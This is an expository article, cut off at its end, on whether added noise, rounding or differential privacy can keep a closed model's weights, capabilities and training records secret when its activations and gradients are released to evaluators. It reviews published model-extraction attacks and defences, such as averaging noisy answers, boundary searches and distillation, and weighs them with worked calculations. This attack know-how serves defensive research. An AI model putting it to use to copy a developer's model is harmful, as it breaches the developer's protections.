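# Noise and differential privacy as protection for a model whose activations and gradients are exposed

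## What is exposed, what is secret, and how noise is measured

A closed model is an AI model that its developer runs on its own servers. Outsiders send in text and get text back, while the developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Researchers who study how such models work, or who test them for dangerous abilities, often want activations, gradients and logits as well. *Activations* are the internal vectors a network computes while processing an input. *Gradients* are the derivatives of a chosen output or loss with respect to inputs, activations or weights. *Logits* are the raw scores a language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before those scores become probabilities.

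A developer can perturb these numbers before releasing them, either by adding random noise or by quantizing, which means rounding each value to one of a small set of levels, such as 256 levels for 8 bits. How much this protects depends on what the developer wants to hide, because different secrets affect the released numbers in very different ways.

Giving outside evaluators access to a model's activations and gradients is still mostly a proposal. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations are black-box, so evaluators see only the model's outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no closed model whose developer provides internal states, and none since GPT-3 (2020) and Jurassic-1 (2021) whose developer provides full output probabilities. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For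 Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that access to activations and gradients lets evaluators find dangerous capabilities that input-output testing misses, but warn that it also makes the model easier to reverse-engineer, perhaps down to its weights. Their safeguards include interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, on-site evaluation and legal agreements. Noise would be a further safeguard, applied to the released activations and gradients themselves.

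For example, a researcher sends a prompt and asks for the activation vector at some middle layer, say 8,192 numbers for each token. The server computes the vector, either rounds each coordinate or adds a random number to it, and returns the result. The researcher may make a million such requests.

### Three secrets

The developer may want to hide a training record, such as a patient's letter. An attacker succeeds by showing that the letter was in the training data or by getting the model to reproduce it.

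The weights are a separate secret. They include, for example, the matrix that turns a language model's last activation vector into logits. An attacker who recovers this matrix, exactly or up to symmetries that don't change the model's behaviour, has carried out weight extraction.

A competitor can also acquire the model's capabilities, such as skill at finding security holes in software, without learning any of its weights. The competitor can do this by distillation, which means training a second model on the original's outputs or activations.

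The distinction is an old one in the privacy literature. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) separates inference about members of the training set from extraction of an equivalent model, and both from "functionality stealing", where the attacker only wants a knock-off that behaves alike. The secrets are not fully independent. Whoever holds the weights also holds the capabilities, and is better placed to go after the training records. The reverse does not follow: a good copy of the capabilities may have entirely different weights. (Much of the work on noisy activations protects a fourth secret, the user's own input, which *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) already treated as a problem apart from training data.)

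### Record-level differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard way to say how well noise hides a training record. Let $M$ be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and releases something: a statistic, a prediction, a whole trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

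$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, whatever an observer sees would have been almost as likely without the record. The pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stricter privacy. Definitions vary in what it means for two datasets to "differ in one record". *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as replacing one record with another, while other definitions add or remove one. The unit can also be everything one person contributed, which is harder to hide than a single example.

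The protection a given $\varepsilon$ provides is easiest to see in membership inference, where an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training set. If the attacker starts at even odds, the bound used in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) caps the success rate at $1 - (1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the cap is 52.50% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73.11% for $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 99.97% (own calculation), so the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, though real attacks may succeed far less often.

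To find the right amount of noise, one needs the *sensitivity* of the released quantity: the largest change that one change in the secret can cause. For a vector-valued function $f$ of the dataset it is

$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} \lVert f(D) - f(D') \rVert_2,$$

with the maximum over all pairs that differ in one record. The Gaussian mechanism then releases $f(D)$ plus normally distributed noise, drawn separately for each coordinate, with standard deviation

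$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

the form that Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, give. The classical proof covers $\varepsilon$ below 1. The formula is safe there but not tight: *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) points out that it demands infinite noise as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, although $\sigma = \Delta/2\delta$ is already enough for $\varepsilon = 0$.

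For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives $\sigma \approx 9.7\Delta$ (the figures in this paragraph are own calculations). In the equivalent description given by Pillutla and colleagues, telling $D$ from $D'$ is then no easier than telling whether a single draw came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution with its mean raised by about 0.10. Every coordinate gets this noise, so for a vector of 8,192 coordinates the noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{8192} \times 9.7\Delta$, or close to 900 times the sensitivity. Whether that is large compared with the vector depends on the size of $\Delta$ relative to the vector's length.

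The sensitivity $\Delta$ is hard to compute. To hide a training record in a released activation, the developer would have to know how much that activation could change if the model were retrained with the record changed. Zhu and colleagues note that computing such sensitivities tightly is NP-hard in general, and that good bounds for predictions exist only for well-behaved learners such as convex ones, which neural networks are not. Developers therefore usually add the noise during training. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent scales down any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed maximum length, which bounds the sensitivity by construction, and adds Gaussian noise before each update. Private prediction, which makes each answer private instead of the model, needs other ways to bound the effect of a record.

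Composition is an important property of differential privacy for a model that answers many questions. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the simplest version, in which the epsilons of successive releases add up, and so do the deltas. A thousand answers at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each therefore have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 10. Finer accounting gives smaller totals, but the total still grows with every answer.

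The other is post-processing, which means that no computation on a released result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. If a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers every activation, gradient and logit that the model later computes for an outsider's prompt. This holds for any number of queries, and the server need not add noise at query time.

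### Fresh, consistent and correlated noise

A noise level $\sigma$ means little until one knows what happens when the same person asks again. *Fresh* noise is a new draw for every query, even a repeated one. If the true value is $a$ and each answer is $a$ plus an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average of $k$ answers is $a$ plus an error with variance $\sigma^2/k$, so a standard deviation of

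$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

A hundred repeats cut the noise tenfold, and ten thousand cut it a hundredfold.

Differential privacy already accounts for averaging over repeated queries. If a developer releases $k$ answers to the same question, changing one record moves all of them, so their combined sensitivity is $\sqrt{k}\,\Delta$. To keep the privacy budget fixed, the developer has to make the noise on each answer $\sqrt{k}$ times larger, which exactly cancels the gain from averaging. A developer that sets the noise level once without limiting the number of queries doesn't have this protection.

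The attacker does not need to repeat a query to reduce the effect of noise. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) shows this in the simple case of a linear function of $d$ inputs. Without noise, $d$ well-chosen queries determine the function exactly. With independent noise, the attacker can fit a linear function to the noisy answers to many different queries. The squared error of the fit falls in proportion to one over the number of queries, the same rate as when averaging repeated answers to one query, but the fit improves the estimate of the whole function instead of its value at one point.

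*Consistent* noise is fixed by the query, so repeating a query returns the same noisy answer and gives an attacker no new information. Diffix, a system that answers counting queries about a database of people, uses this kind of noise. Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022) call it "sticky" in *Diffix Elm*. The software computes a seed from the query's conditions and the people it covers, then generates the noise from that seed. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) had already described a way around this protection in an earlier version of Diffix. The attacker builds pairs of queries so that much of the noise cancels in their difference. Because rerunning a pair would return the same answers, the attacker gets more samples from other pairs for which the same relation holds.

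Consistent noise works to the extent that the server can recognize equivalent queries. Diffix Elm makes this easier by permitting very few kinds of query, but it is much harder with free text. In most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that share their first five tokens have the same true activation at the fifth. If the server seeds its noise from the whole prompt, an attacker can get a new draw of noise for that activation by changing the ending. Seeding from the shared beginning prevents this, but it doesn't protect against paraphrases or an attacker who fits a function across unrelated prompts.

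Noise is *correlated* when its values on different queries depend on one another. Private training and defence against copying use such noise in nearly opposite ways. For private training, Pillutla and colleagues describe noise that partly cancels from one step to the next, so that it harms the finished model less. A defender against copying wants errors that lean the same way, so that averaging can't fully remove them. If the errors in $k$ answers each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/k\right)$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the noise stays above about 32% of its original value however many answers an attacker averages (own calculation, assuming the same correlation between every pair). This example overstates the protection,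 because equal correlation everywhere amounts to one common offset on all answers, and an attacker who needs only the differences between answers can subtract it. A serious design has to correlate the errors in a pattern that the attacker can't remove so easily.

### Rounding as noise

Quantization involves no randomness, yet it often behaves much like noise. Let the levels lie a step $q$ apart. Rounding to the nearest level leaves an error between $-q/2$ and $q/2$. If the signal ranges over many steps, the error is close to uniform on that interval, with variance

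$$\frac{1}{q}\int_{-q/2}^{q/2} e^2\,de = \frac{q^2}{12},$$

a standard deviation of about $0.29q$. For activations between $-4$ and $4$, 256 levels give a step of about 0.03 and an effective noise of 0.009. With 16 levels the step is 0.5 and the noise 0.14 (own calculation, for evenly spaced levels). Each bit removed doubles it.

Rounding stops resembling added noise when the signal varies by less than one step, $q$. Either the rounded value stays the same and the variation disappears, or a tiny change crosses a rounding boundary and appears as a full step. An attacker who can change the input by small known amounts can watch for that jump and use it to locate the true value to within much less than $q$.

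Rounding also behaves like consistent noise, in that repeating a query reveals nothing new. On its own, it gives no useful differential privacy guarantee. If changing one record pushes a value across a rounding boundary, one output has probability 1 under $D$ and probability 0 under $D'$, so the differential privacy inequality holds only with $\delta = 1$, which every mechanism satisfies.

### What the researcher reads

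The same perturbation also affects the legitimate user, and how much it interferes with their research depends on which parts of the activations and gradients their method uses. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a single weighted sum of an activation vector's coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the whole activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents something a person can recognize. Attribution methods estimate how much each input or internal component contributed to an output, commonly by multiplying a gradient by an activation or by the difference between two activations, so noise can enter through both factors.

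There are three views on whether noise can protect the model itself. One is that noise strong enough for differential privacy also protects the model, since an attacker who sees only noisy values has less information for reconstructing it. Another is that record-level privacy protects individual records but leaves the weights and capabilities exposed, because the noise is scaled to the effect of one record, which barely changes the outputs, while the weights and capabilities shape every output. Wang and colleagues develop a third view, that noise can protect a model if the defender designs the noise from the start to hinder copying, with errors that depend on the queries and on how the attacker is likely to learn from them.

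## The view that privacy noise also protects the model

Everything an outsider learns about a closed model's weights from querying it has to come through the server's answers. Suppose the server computes an activation vector $a$ from the weights $W$ and a prompt, and releases $y$, which is $a$ plus noise drawn independently of the weights. Let $I(W;y)$ be the mutual information between the two, meaning the number of bits by which seeing $y$ reduces an attacker's uncertainty about $W$. Then

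$$I(W;y) \le I(W;a),$$

because $y$ contains nothing about the weights that wasn't already in $a$. Gaussian noise also puts a ceiling on the amount. If each of the $d$ coordinates has variance at most $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, one answer carries at most

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits. With fresh noise, $k$ answers carry at most $k$ times as much, however cleverly the attacker chooses the prompts.

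For example, a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits. If a server releases exact activation vectors with 8,192 coordinates of 16 bits each, about a million vectors could hold the whole model. If the server adds noise as strong as the signal, each vector carries at most 4,096 bits, and a full copy needs at least 31 million vectors. A researcher limited to a million vectors could then learn at most about 3% of the bits (own calculation, assuming the weights can't be compressed). The best argument that privacy noise also protects the model is that noise reduces how much each answer leaks, and a cap on the number of answers limits the total.

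Differential privacy limits how much someone copying the model can learn, because a developer that keeps to a fixed privacy budget has to add more noise or stop answering as the budget runs out. The copier then runs short of useful answers. Some attackers also think of copying as gathering information. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) defines a "Max-Information" attack, in which the attacker chooses queries to maximize the mutual information between the original's predictions and the copy's.

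The argument is right that noise slows copying, but it gives little indication of how much. The 31 million vectors are a minimum for recovering every bit of every weight. An attacker who wants one matrix, or just a model that behaves similarly, needs far fewer bits, and the bound doesn't show how many. The noise in the example is also as strong as the signal, whereas noise for record-level privacy is scaled to the effect of one training record. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether realistic noise slows copying enough to matter.

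### Randomizing answers near the decision boundary

The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) points out that differential privacy was not originally meant to prevent model extraction. A defender who wants to use it for this purpose therefore has to redefine what it hides. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) do this in *BDPL* for classifiers that return one of two labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". They hide the decision boundary, which is the surface in the space of inputs where the label changes. Their boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) sits between the classifier and the user.

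BDPL responds to attacks that search for a model's decision boundary. The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, queries the model at the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. A few steps locate a boundary point precisely. The attacker collects many such points and trains a copy of the model on them.

To interfere with this search, the model's owner picks a distance $r$ and treats every input closer than $r$ to the boundary as sensitive. A query then goes through these steps:

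1. If someone has already sent exactly this input, the server returns the stored answer. The noise is therefore consistent.
2. Otherwise the server computes the true label.
3. It checks whether the boundary is near by moving each of the input's $d$ coordinates up and down by $r$ and classifying the resulting $2d$ points. If any of them gets a different label, the input is sensitive. (If no label changes, the boundary could still be close in a diagonal direction, unless one measures distance as the sum of the coordinate differences and the boundary is locally flat.)
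4. For a sensitive input, the server returns the true label with probability $p$ and the wrong one with probability $1-p$, then stores the answer. For any other input it returns the true label.

The value of $p$ comes from a condition modelled on differential privacy. Take two sensitive inputs with true labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the labels that the server returns. Zheng and colleagues require

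$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[y_1 = y_2 \mid A_1, A_2]}{\Pr[y_1 \ne y_2 \mid A_1, A_2]} \le e^{\varepsilon},$$

so that an attacker who sees both answers can hardly tell whether the two inputs lie on the same side of the boundary. The rule that satisfies this, if the attacker starts at even odds, is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2 + 2e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The server returns its true answer for a sensitive input 53.5% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 84% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ (own calculation). The inequality looks like ordinary differential privacy, but it doesn't involve training records. BDPL therefore doesn't guarantee privacy for those records, nor does a record-level guarantee cover the boundary.

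This disrupts the final steps of a search. With $r = 1/8$, every halfway point falls in the sensitive zone once the search has narrowed to an interval of length 0.25. Reaching a precision of 0.05 then takes three more answers, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ all three are true only about 15% of the time (own calculation).

Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that the attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. The definition doesn't support that, because it compares only two answers at a time. BDPL doesn't add up the budget over all answers, as ordinary differential privacy does. An attacker who asks about 540 different inputs on the same side of the boundary, all within the zone, can identify that side by majority vote with 95% confidence, even at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (own calculation). An attacker who fits a model to all the noisy labels is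 in effect taking such votes.

BDPL reduced copying somewhat in the experiments. Zheng and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks (20 hidden neurons) on two standard datasets, one for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones and one for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000. The attacker knew the type of model and sent up to 20,000 queries. With $r = 1/8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the extraction rate (the share of test inputs on which the copy agrees with the original) fell by up to 12%, but BDPL gave little protection during the first 5,000 queries. Flipping labels at random across all inputs worked less well. When the researchers tuned this uniform flipping to give the same overall extraction rate as BDPL on one of the mushroom models, BDPL's rate on sensitive inputs was 5 to 7% lower.

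The harm to ordinary users was of similar size. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the server still returned the true label for over 80% of queries, and in the fourth it did so for fewer. Zheng, Ye and colleagues report a case where the effects on the attacker and on users can be compared, in a longer article published in December 2020, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. Without the defence, the attacker's copy reached 97% agreement with the original after 15,000 queries. BDPL reduced this to about 90% and made 11% of the answers to users wrong. They consider this worthwhile because the attacker had needed all 15,000 queries to gain those seven points. But the copy still agreed with the original about as often as the defended service did, although the comparison is rough because they measured the copy's agreement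 on random points and users' errors on real test data. The copy can be as faithful as the service because training on many noisy labels averages out some of the random errors, whereas a user with a single question gets whichever label the server returns.

The privacy parameter also had little effect. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.64 to 0.01 reduces the chance of a true answer in the zone from 78% to 53.5% (own calculation), but it reduced extraction by at most 4%. Widening the zone from $1/64$ to $1/8$ reduced extraction by up to 12%, so the protection came mostly from randomizing a larger share of the answers. In the later article, $\varepsilon$ matters much more for a variant that randomizes every answer, with more flips closer to the boundary. The same reduction in $\varepsilon$ cut extraction by up to 25% for logistic regression and 15% for neural networks, and also changed the share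 of true answers by 35%.

BDPL protected larger models less. In the later article, Zheng and colleagues defended convolutional networks that classify small images against an attacker who queried them with ordinary photographs from a public collection. Extraction fell by 1.5% when the attacker chose photographs at random. When the attacker favoured photographs near the boundary, it fell by 4% on handwritten digits and 2.7% on coloured objects. In both cases just under 10% of the answers to users were wrong. Few ordinary photographs fall near the boundary, so an attacker who uses them rarely gets a noisy answer.

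### A budget that runs out

BDPL never raises its noise, however much a user has already learned. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that exploits this kind of fixed noise, then proposes an adaptive defence.

The attack applies most directly to logistic regression. A model with $n$ inputs has $n+1$ coefficients, and an attacker can solve for the coefficients exactly using exact answers to $n+1$ independent queries. If the server adds noise, the attacker sends each query several times and averages the answers. The attacker tests whether the noise looks Gaussian or Laplace (a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails), computes a 95% confidence interval for each true answer, and doubles the number of repeats until the intervals are narrow enough. For neural networks,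 the attacker instead trains a substitute model on the averaged answers.

The defence has two parts. A monitor compares each query and its answer with the training data, subtracts what overlaps with earlier queries, and adds the remainder to an estimate $L$ of how much has leaked. The owner sets a threshold $T$ for tolerable leakage and a total budget $\varepsilon$. The next answer gets a privacy parameter of

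$$\varepsilon_{\text{next}} = \frac{3\varepsilon}{2T}\sqrt{1 - \frac{L}{T}},$$

which is their rule rearranged. The noise increases slowly at first and steeply near the end. Halfway to the threshold the parameter is still at 71% of its starting value, at 90% of the threshold it is at 32%, and at 99% it is at 10% (own calculation). The server deducts each answer from the total budget, and once nothing is left it stops answering.

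Yan and colleagues tested this on four small datasets, the largest with 8,124 rows and 112 input features. Agreement between models protected by BDPL and their copies stayed above 80%, close to the result with no protection. Under the monitored defence, the copies' accuracy stayed between 50 and 60%, which is not much better than guessing when there are two equally common classes. Yan and colleagues also point out that the extraction rate in BDPL's own experiments comes close to 90% when the attacker sends many queries.

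The comparison is not quite fair to BDPL. It used $\varepsilon = 1$, where BDPL flips 16% of sensitive labels, instead of the original setting of 0.01, where it flips 46% (own calculation). It also doesn't mention BDPL's store of past answers, which should make repeating the same query useless. According to *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, BDPL fails against a later attack when it lacks this store. Still, the store matches only exact repeats, so an attacker could probably get new noise by changing an input very slightly.

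The monitored defence is the strongest evidence for this view. Over 20,000 queries, the protected service kept an accuracy of about 84 to 96%, depending on the budget and the threshold, while the copies were nearly useless. In practice, this works only if the server knows which queries come from the copier. An attacker can get around a separate leakage count for each account by opening more accounts, while a single count across all accounts gives honest users the noise that the attacker caused. Yan and colleagues leave collusion between accounts mostly to the design of the service.

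The monitor's estimate also lags somewhat behind the true leakage. In one test on an unprotected spam filter, it estimated that 61% of the model had leaked when the true figure was 70%, after 17 repeats of each query. That is only about 800 queries (own calculation, from 46 input features), so a threshold that protects such a small model would have to be strict enough to catch ordinary customers too. Yan and colleagues say that the defence slows the attack instead of eliminating it, and that it performs worse on models with many inputs. Much of the protection seems to come from the limit on useful answers, and a developer could get some of that protection from a plain query limit, without noise.

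### Worse copies and worse targets

Copies can also get worse because the original did, which is hard to rule out in Karmakar and Basu's experiments. Their attack, Marich, receives only the predicted label for each query and is designed to use as few queries as possible. It first picks inputs from a public dataset on which the current copy is most uncertain, then narrows these to a varied subset, and finally keeps the ones most similar to inputs on which the copy and the original have disagreed. With 1,863 pictures of handwritten letters as queries, Marich produced a copy with 74.0% accuracy from an ordinary logistic regression that classified handwritten digits with 90.8% accuracy.

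To test privacy as a defence, they trained digit classifiers with differentially private stochastic gradient descent at $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and one without privacy. The copies of the private models were about 2.3 to 7.4% less accurate than the copy of the ordinary one. That is a small effect for such strict privacy budgets, and it may not reflect any protection. Private training usually makes a model less accurate, so even a perfect copy would be less accurate too. Comparing each copy's predictions with those of the private model it came from would separate the two explanations. If they agree as often as an ordinary model and its copy do, the attack worked just as well on the private models.

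Karmakar and Basu also added Laplace noise to the answers of a normally trained model. The copies became slightly worse at $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, and much worse at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The noise at these settings has a standard deviation of 0.18, 0.71 and 5.7 times the sensitivity (own calculation), which is the biggest change the noise is meant to hide. So the noise made a large difference only when it was several times larger than the sensitivity, and every honest user would have received equally noisy answers.

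In one experiment, the noise did not change the model's predictions. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) studied services that explain their decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a modified input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. These inputs tend to lie near the decision boundary and they resemble the training data, so they are useful to someone copying the model as well as to the applicant.

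In this set-up, a separate network generates the explanations. The defence trains this generator with differential privacy and leaves the classifier unchanged. The attacker sends up to 1,000 random inputs, collects the explanation and the classifier's probabilities for each, and distils a smaller network from this data.

On a credit-risk dataset, with 50 to 200 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 83 to 87% of test cases when the attacker had ordinary explanations, and on 60 to 75% when the explanations were private. The drop between the lower ends of these ranges is 23 points, about twice the most that BDPL achieved with a fixed zone. But an attacker with no explanations did about as well as one with private explanations. Over the full range of query counts, agreement on the credit data was 57 to 79% with no explanations and 60 to 83% with private ones. On a house-price dataset,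 private explanations were, if anything, worse than none, with agreement of 59 to 68% compared with 59 to 75%.

The noise therefore removed nearly all of the advantage the explanations had given the attacker. Whether that counts as protecting the model depends on how useful the explanations still are to an honest user, and Ezzeddine and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the explanations suffered. If the explanations have become useless to the applicant too, the service could get the same protection by not offering them. The attacker could also still reach about 80% agreement on the credit data from the predictions alone, because the defence doesn't alter them.

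These experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and all of them target classifiers, mostly small ones. The results are hard to apply to a language model that releases activations, especially those for BDPL. BDPL flips labels, and Zheng and colleagues concede that it can't stop attacks that need the model's probabilities. Those probabilities can be computed from logits. Checking whether an input is sensitive also takes up to two extra runs of the model per input coordinate, or over 6,000 for a small colour image (own calculation). Zheng and colleagues suggest running the check at a narrow middle layer instead, and extending the method to numerical answers, but leave both to future work.

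## The view that record-level privacy guards a different secret

BDPL needed a new definition of differential privacy to hide a decision boundary with noise, because the standard definition concerns training records. According to the second view, even a strict guarantee about records does not, in general, limit what an outsider can learn about a model's weights or capabilities.

Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, made the point early. They had copied logistic regressions hosted by Amazon with between 278 and 1,485 queries each, for at most 15 cents, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Turning to defences, they wrote that one shouldn't expect record-level differential privacy to prevent this, because it "is not defined to do so". Their example is a useless learning algorithm that throws away the training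 data and sets every coefficient to zero. The result is the same whatever the records were, so $\varepsilon = 0$, the strictest possible budget. An attacker can still recover all the coefficients by solving a few linear equations. (When Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, later tried noise on the training data against their own extraction attack, it didn't help.)

### What the definition compares

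Let $T$ be the training procedure, so that the weights are $W = T(D)$, and suppose that $T$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy. For any prompt, the server computes some function $g(W)$, such as an activation vector or a gradient. For a set $S$ of possible answers, let $g^{-1}(S)$ be the set of all weights that lead to an answer in $S$. Then

$$\Pr[g(T(D)) \in S] = \Pr[T(D) \in g^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[T(D') \in g^{-1}(S)] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(T(D')) \in S] + \delta.$$

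This proves the post-processing property for any $g$, including the function that returns the weights unchanged. A developer can therefore publish every weight of a privately trained model without using any more of the privacy budget, so record-level privacy does not imply any secrecy for the weights.

The inequality compares two datasets. To hide the weights, one would have to compare two models and ask whether their answers look alike.

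### VaultGemma: private records, public weights

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy and published it with open weights. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes it as the largest such model to date. Its privacy budget is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Anyone can download the model, read its activations and compute gradients on as many prompts as they like without changing this budget.

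Under the information measure from the previous section, publishing VaultGemma reveals at most about 2.9 bits about any single training sequence, if one ignores $\delta$. It also reveals all 16 billion bits of the weights (own calculation, assuming 16 bits per weight).

The guarantee has limits even for records. The team packed documents into sequences, so one sequence can contain several documents and a long document can span several sequences. Some documents also entered the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. For a short document that appears seven times, the combined $\varepsilon$ can reach 14 (own calculation), which rules out practically nothing. In practice, however, when the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the earlier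 Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of their training text in this test.

The same arithmetic explains why the guarantee can't protect the model as a whole. Epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records that differ. A model with noticeably different abilities would probably come from data that differs in millions of sequences, which would make epsilon so large that the inequality guarantees practically nothing.

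Private training did make the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and 6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' text was factually correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43%, Gemma 3 52% and GPT-2 28%. On science topics, VaultGemma and GPT-2 both scored about 39%. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe rather than from privacy. Anyone can still take the abilities that VaultGemma has, so private training would protect a developer's capabilities mostly by reducing them.

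In *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, Trieu and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training makes a small time-series classifier harder to copy through its answers alone. They trained the classifier with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) at increasing levels of noise. The attacker queried it with 30% of the test set plus slightly altered versions of the same inputs, saw only the top label for each, and trained a substitute. The original was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the substitute at the lowest noise level and 2.4 points more accurate at the highest.

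Trieu and colleagues conclude that private training dampens stealing. But they treat a larger gap as a sign of harder extraction, and at this query budget the gap shrank as the noise increased. This doesn't show that private models are easier to copy, because the original's accuracy also fell, from about 72% to about 60%, which on a two-class problem leaves little room for the copy to be worse. As with Karmakar and Basu's experiments, one would need to know how often the copy and the original agree.

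### Noise for a model trained without privacy

A developer that trained its model in the ordinary way has no guarantee to pass on, so it would have to add noise to the answers. Take a layer with 4,096 coordinates whose root-mean-square size is 1. The activation vector then has length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Its sensitivity to one training record is unknown, but the developer can impose a limit by clipping, which means scaling down any vector longer than 64. Two clipped vectors are at most 128 apart, when they point in opposite directions, so $\Delta = 128$. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon$ just under 1, the Gaussian mechanism needs

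$$\sigma = \frac{128\sqrt{2\ln(1.25 \times 10^{6})}}{\varepsilon} \approx 680$$

on every coordinate (the figures in this paragraph are own calculations). A tighter version of the formula brings this down to about 540. Either way, the noise is hundreds of times larger than the typical value it covers. At $\sigma = 680$, someone trying to tell apart two activation vectors that point in opposite directions, the largest difference there can be, would get it right 54% of the time from one answer. And this is the noise for a single answer. To give a thousand answers under the same budget, the developer would have to raise it to over 21,000.

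Noise at this level protects the weights, because the limit of 128 applies to any two clipped vectors, including vectors from two entirely different models. But the noise does this by hiding everything, so the researcher gets nothing useful.

If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, record-level privacy requires no noise on the activations, so the weights get no protection. If it trained the model in the ordinary way, the only noise level that it can prove sufficient makes the activations useless. It could instead estimate how much activations typically move when a few records change, and add much less noise, scaled to that estimate. This might well hide the records in practice, but it would barely hide the weights, because they determine the whole activation vector and not just the small part that depends on one record.

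### Why the noise of private training does not carry over

DP-SGD already adds noise to gradients, so it may seem natural to add the same noise to the gradients a researcher asks for. But that noise hides one example among many. For a batch of $B$ examples whose gradients $g_i$ it clips to a maximum length $C$, DP-SGD computes

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

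For VaultGemma, $B$ was about 518,000 and $\sigma$ about 0.61. After the division by $B$, the noise on each coordinate is about a millionth of $C$, and the whole noise vector, over a billion coordinates, has a length of about $0.04C$ (the figures here and in the next paragraph are own calculations). This small amount of noise can hide an example because the example's own share of the average is at most $C/B$. But including an example can still shift the result by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise, so the noise would protect it poorly if an observer knew which batches contained it. Random selection makes up for this, because a given sequence has only about a 0.004% chance of being in any one batch and the observer doesn't know which batches it is in.

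A researcher chooses one prompt and gets the gradient for that prompt alone, not averaged with others in a batch. If the server added the noise $z$ at the level used before averaging, the noise would be at least 19,000 times as long as the gradient. If the server scaled the noise down as in training, its length would be only about $0.04C$, which is little protection for a gradient of length $C$. The researcher already knows the prompt, so the secret to protect is the weights. The gradient reveals information about the weights because it depends on them, but DP-SGD doesn't scale its noise to differences between one set of weights and another.

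### Private prediction

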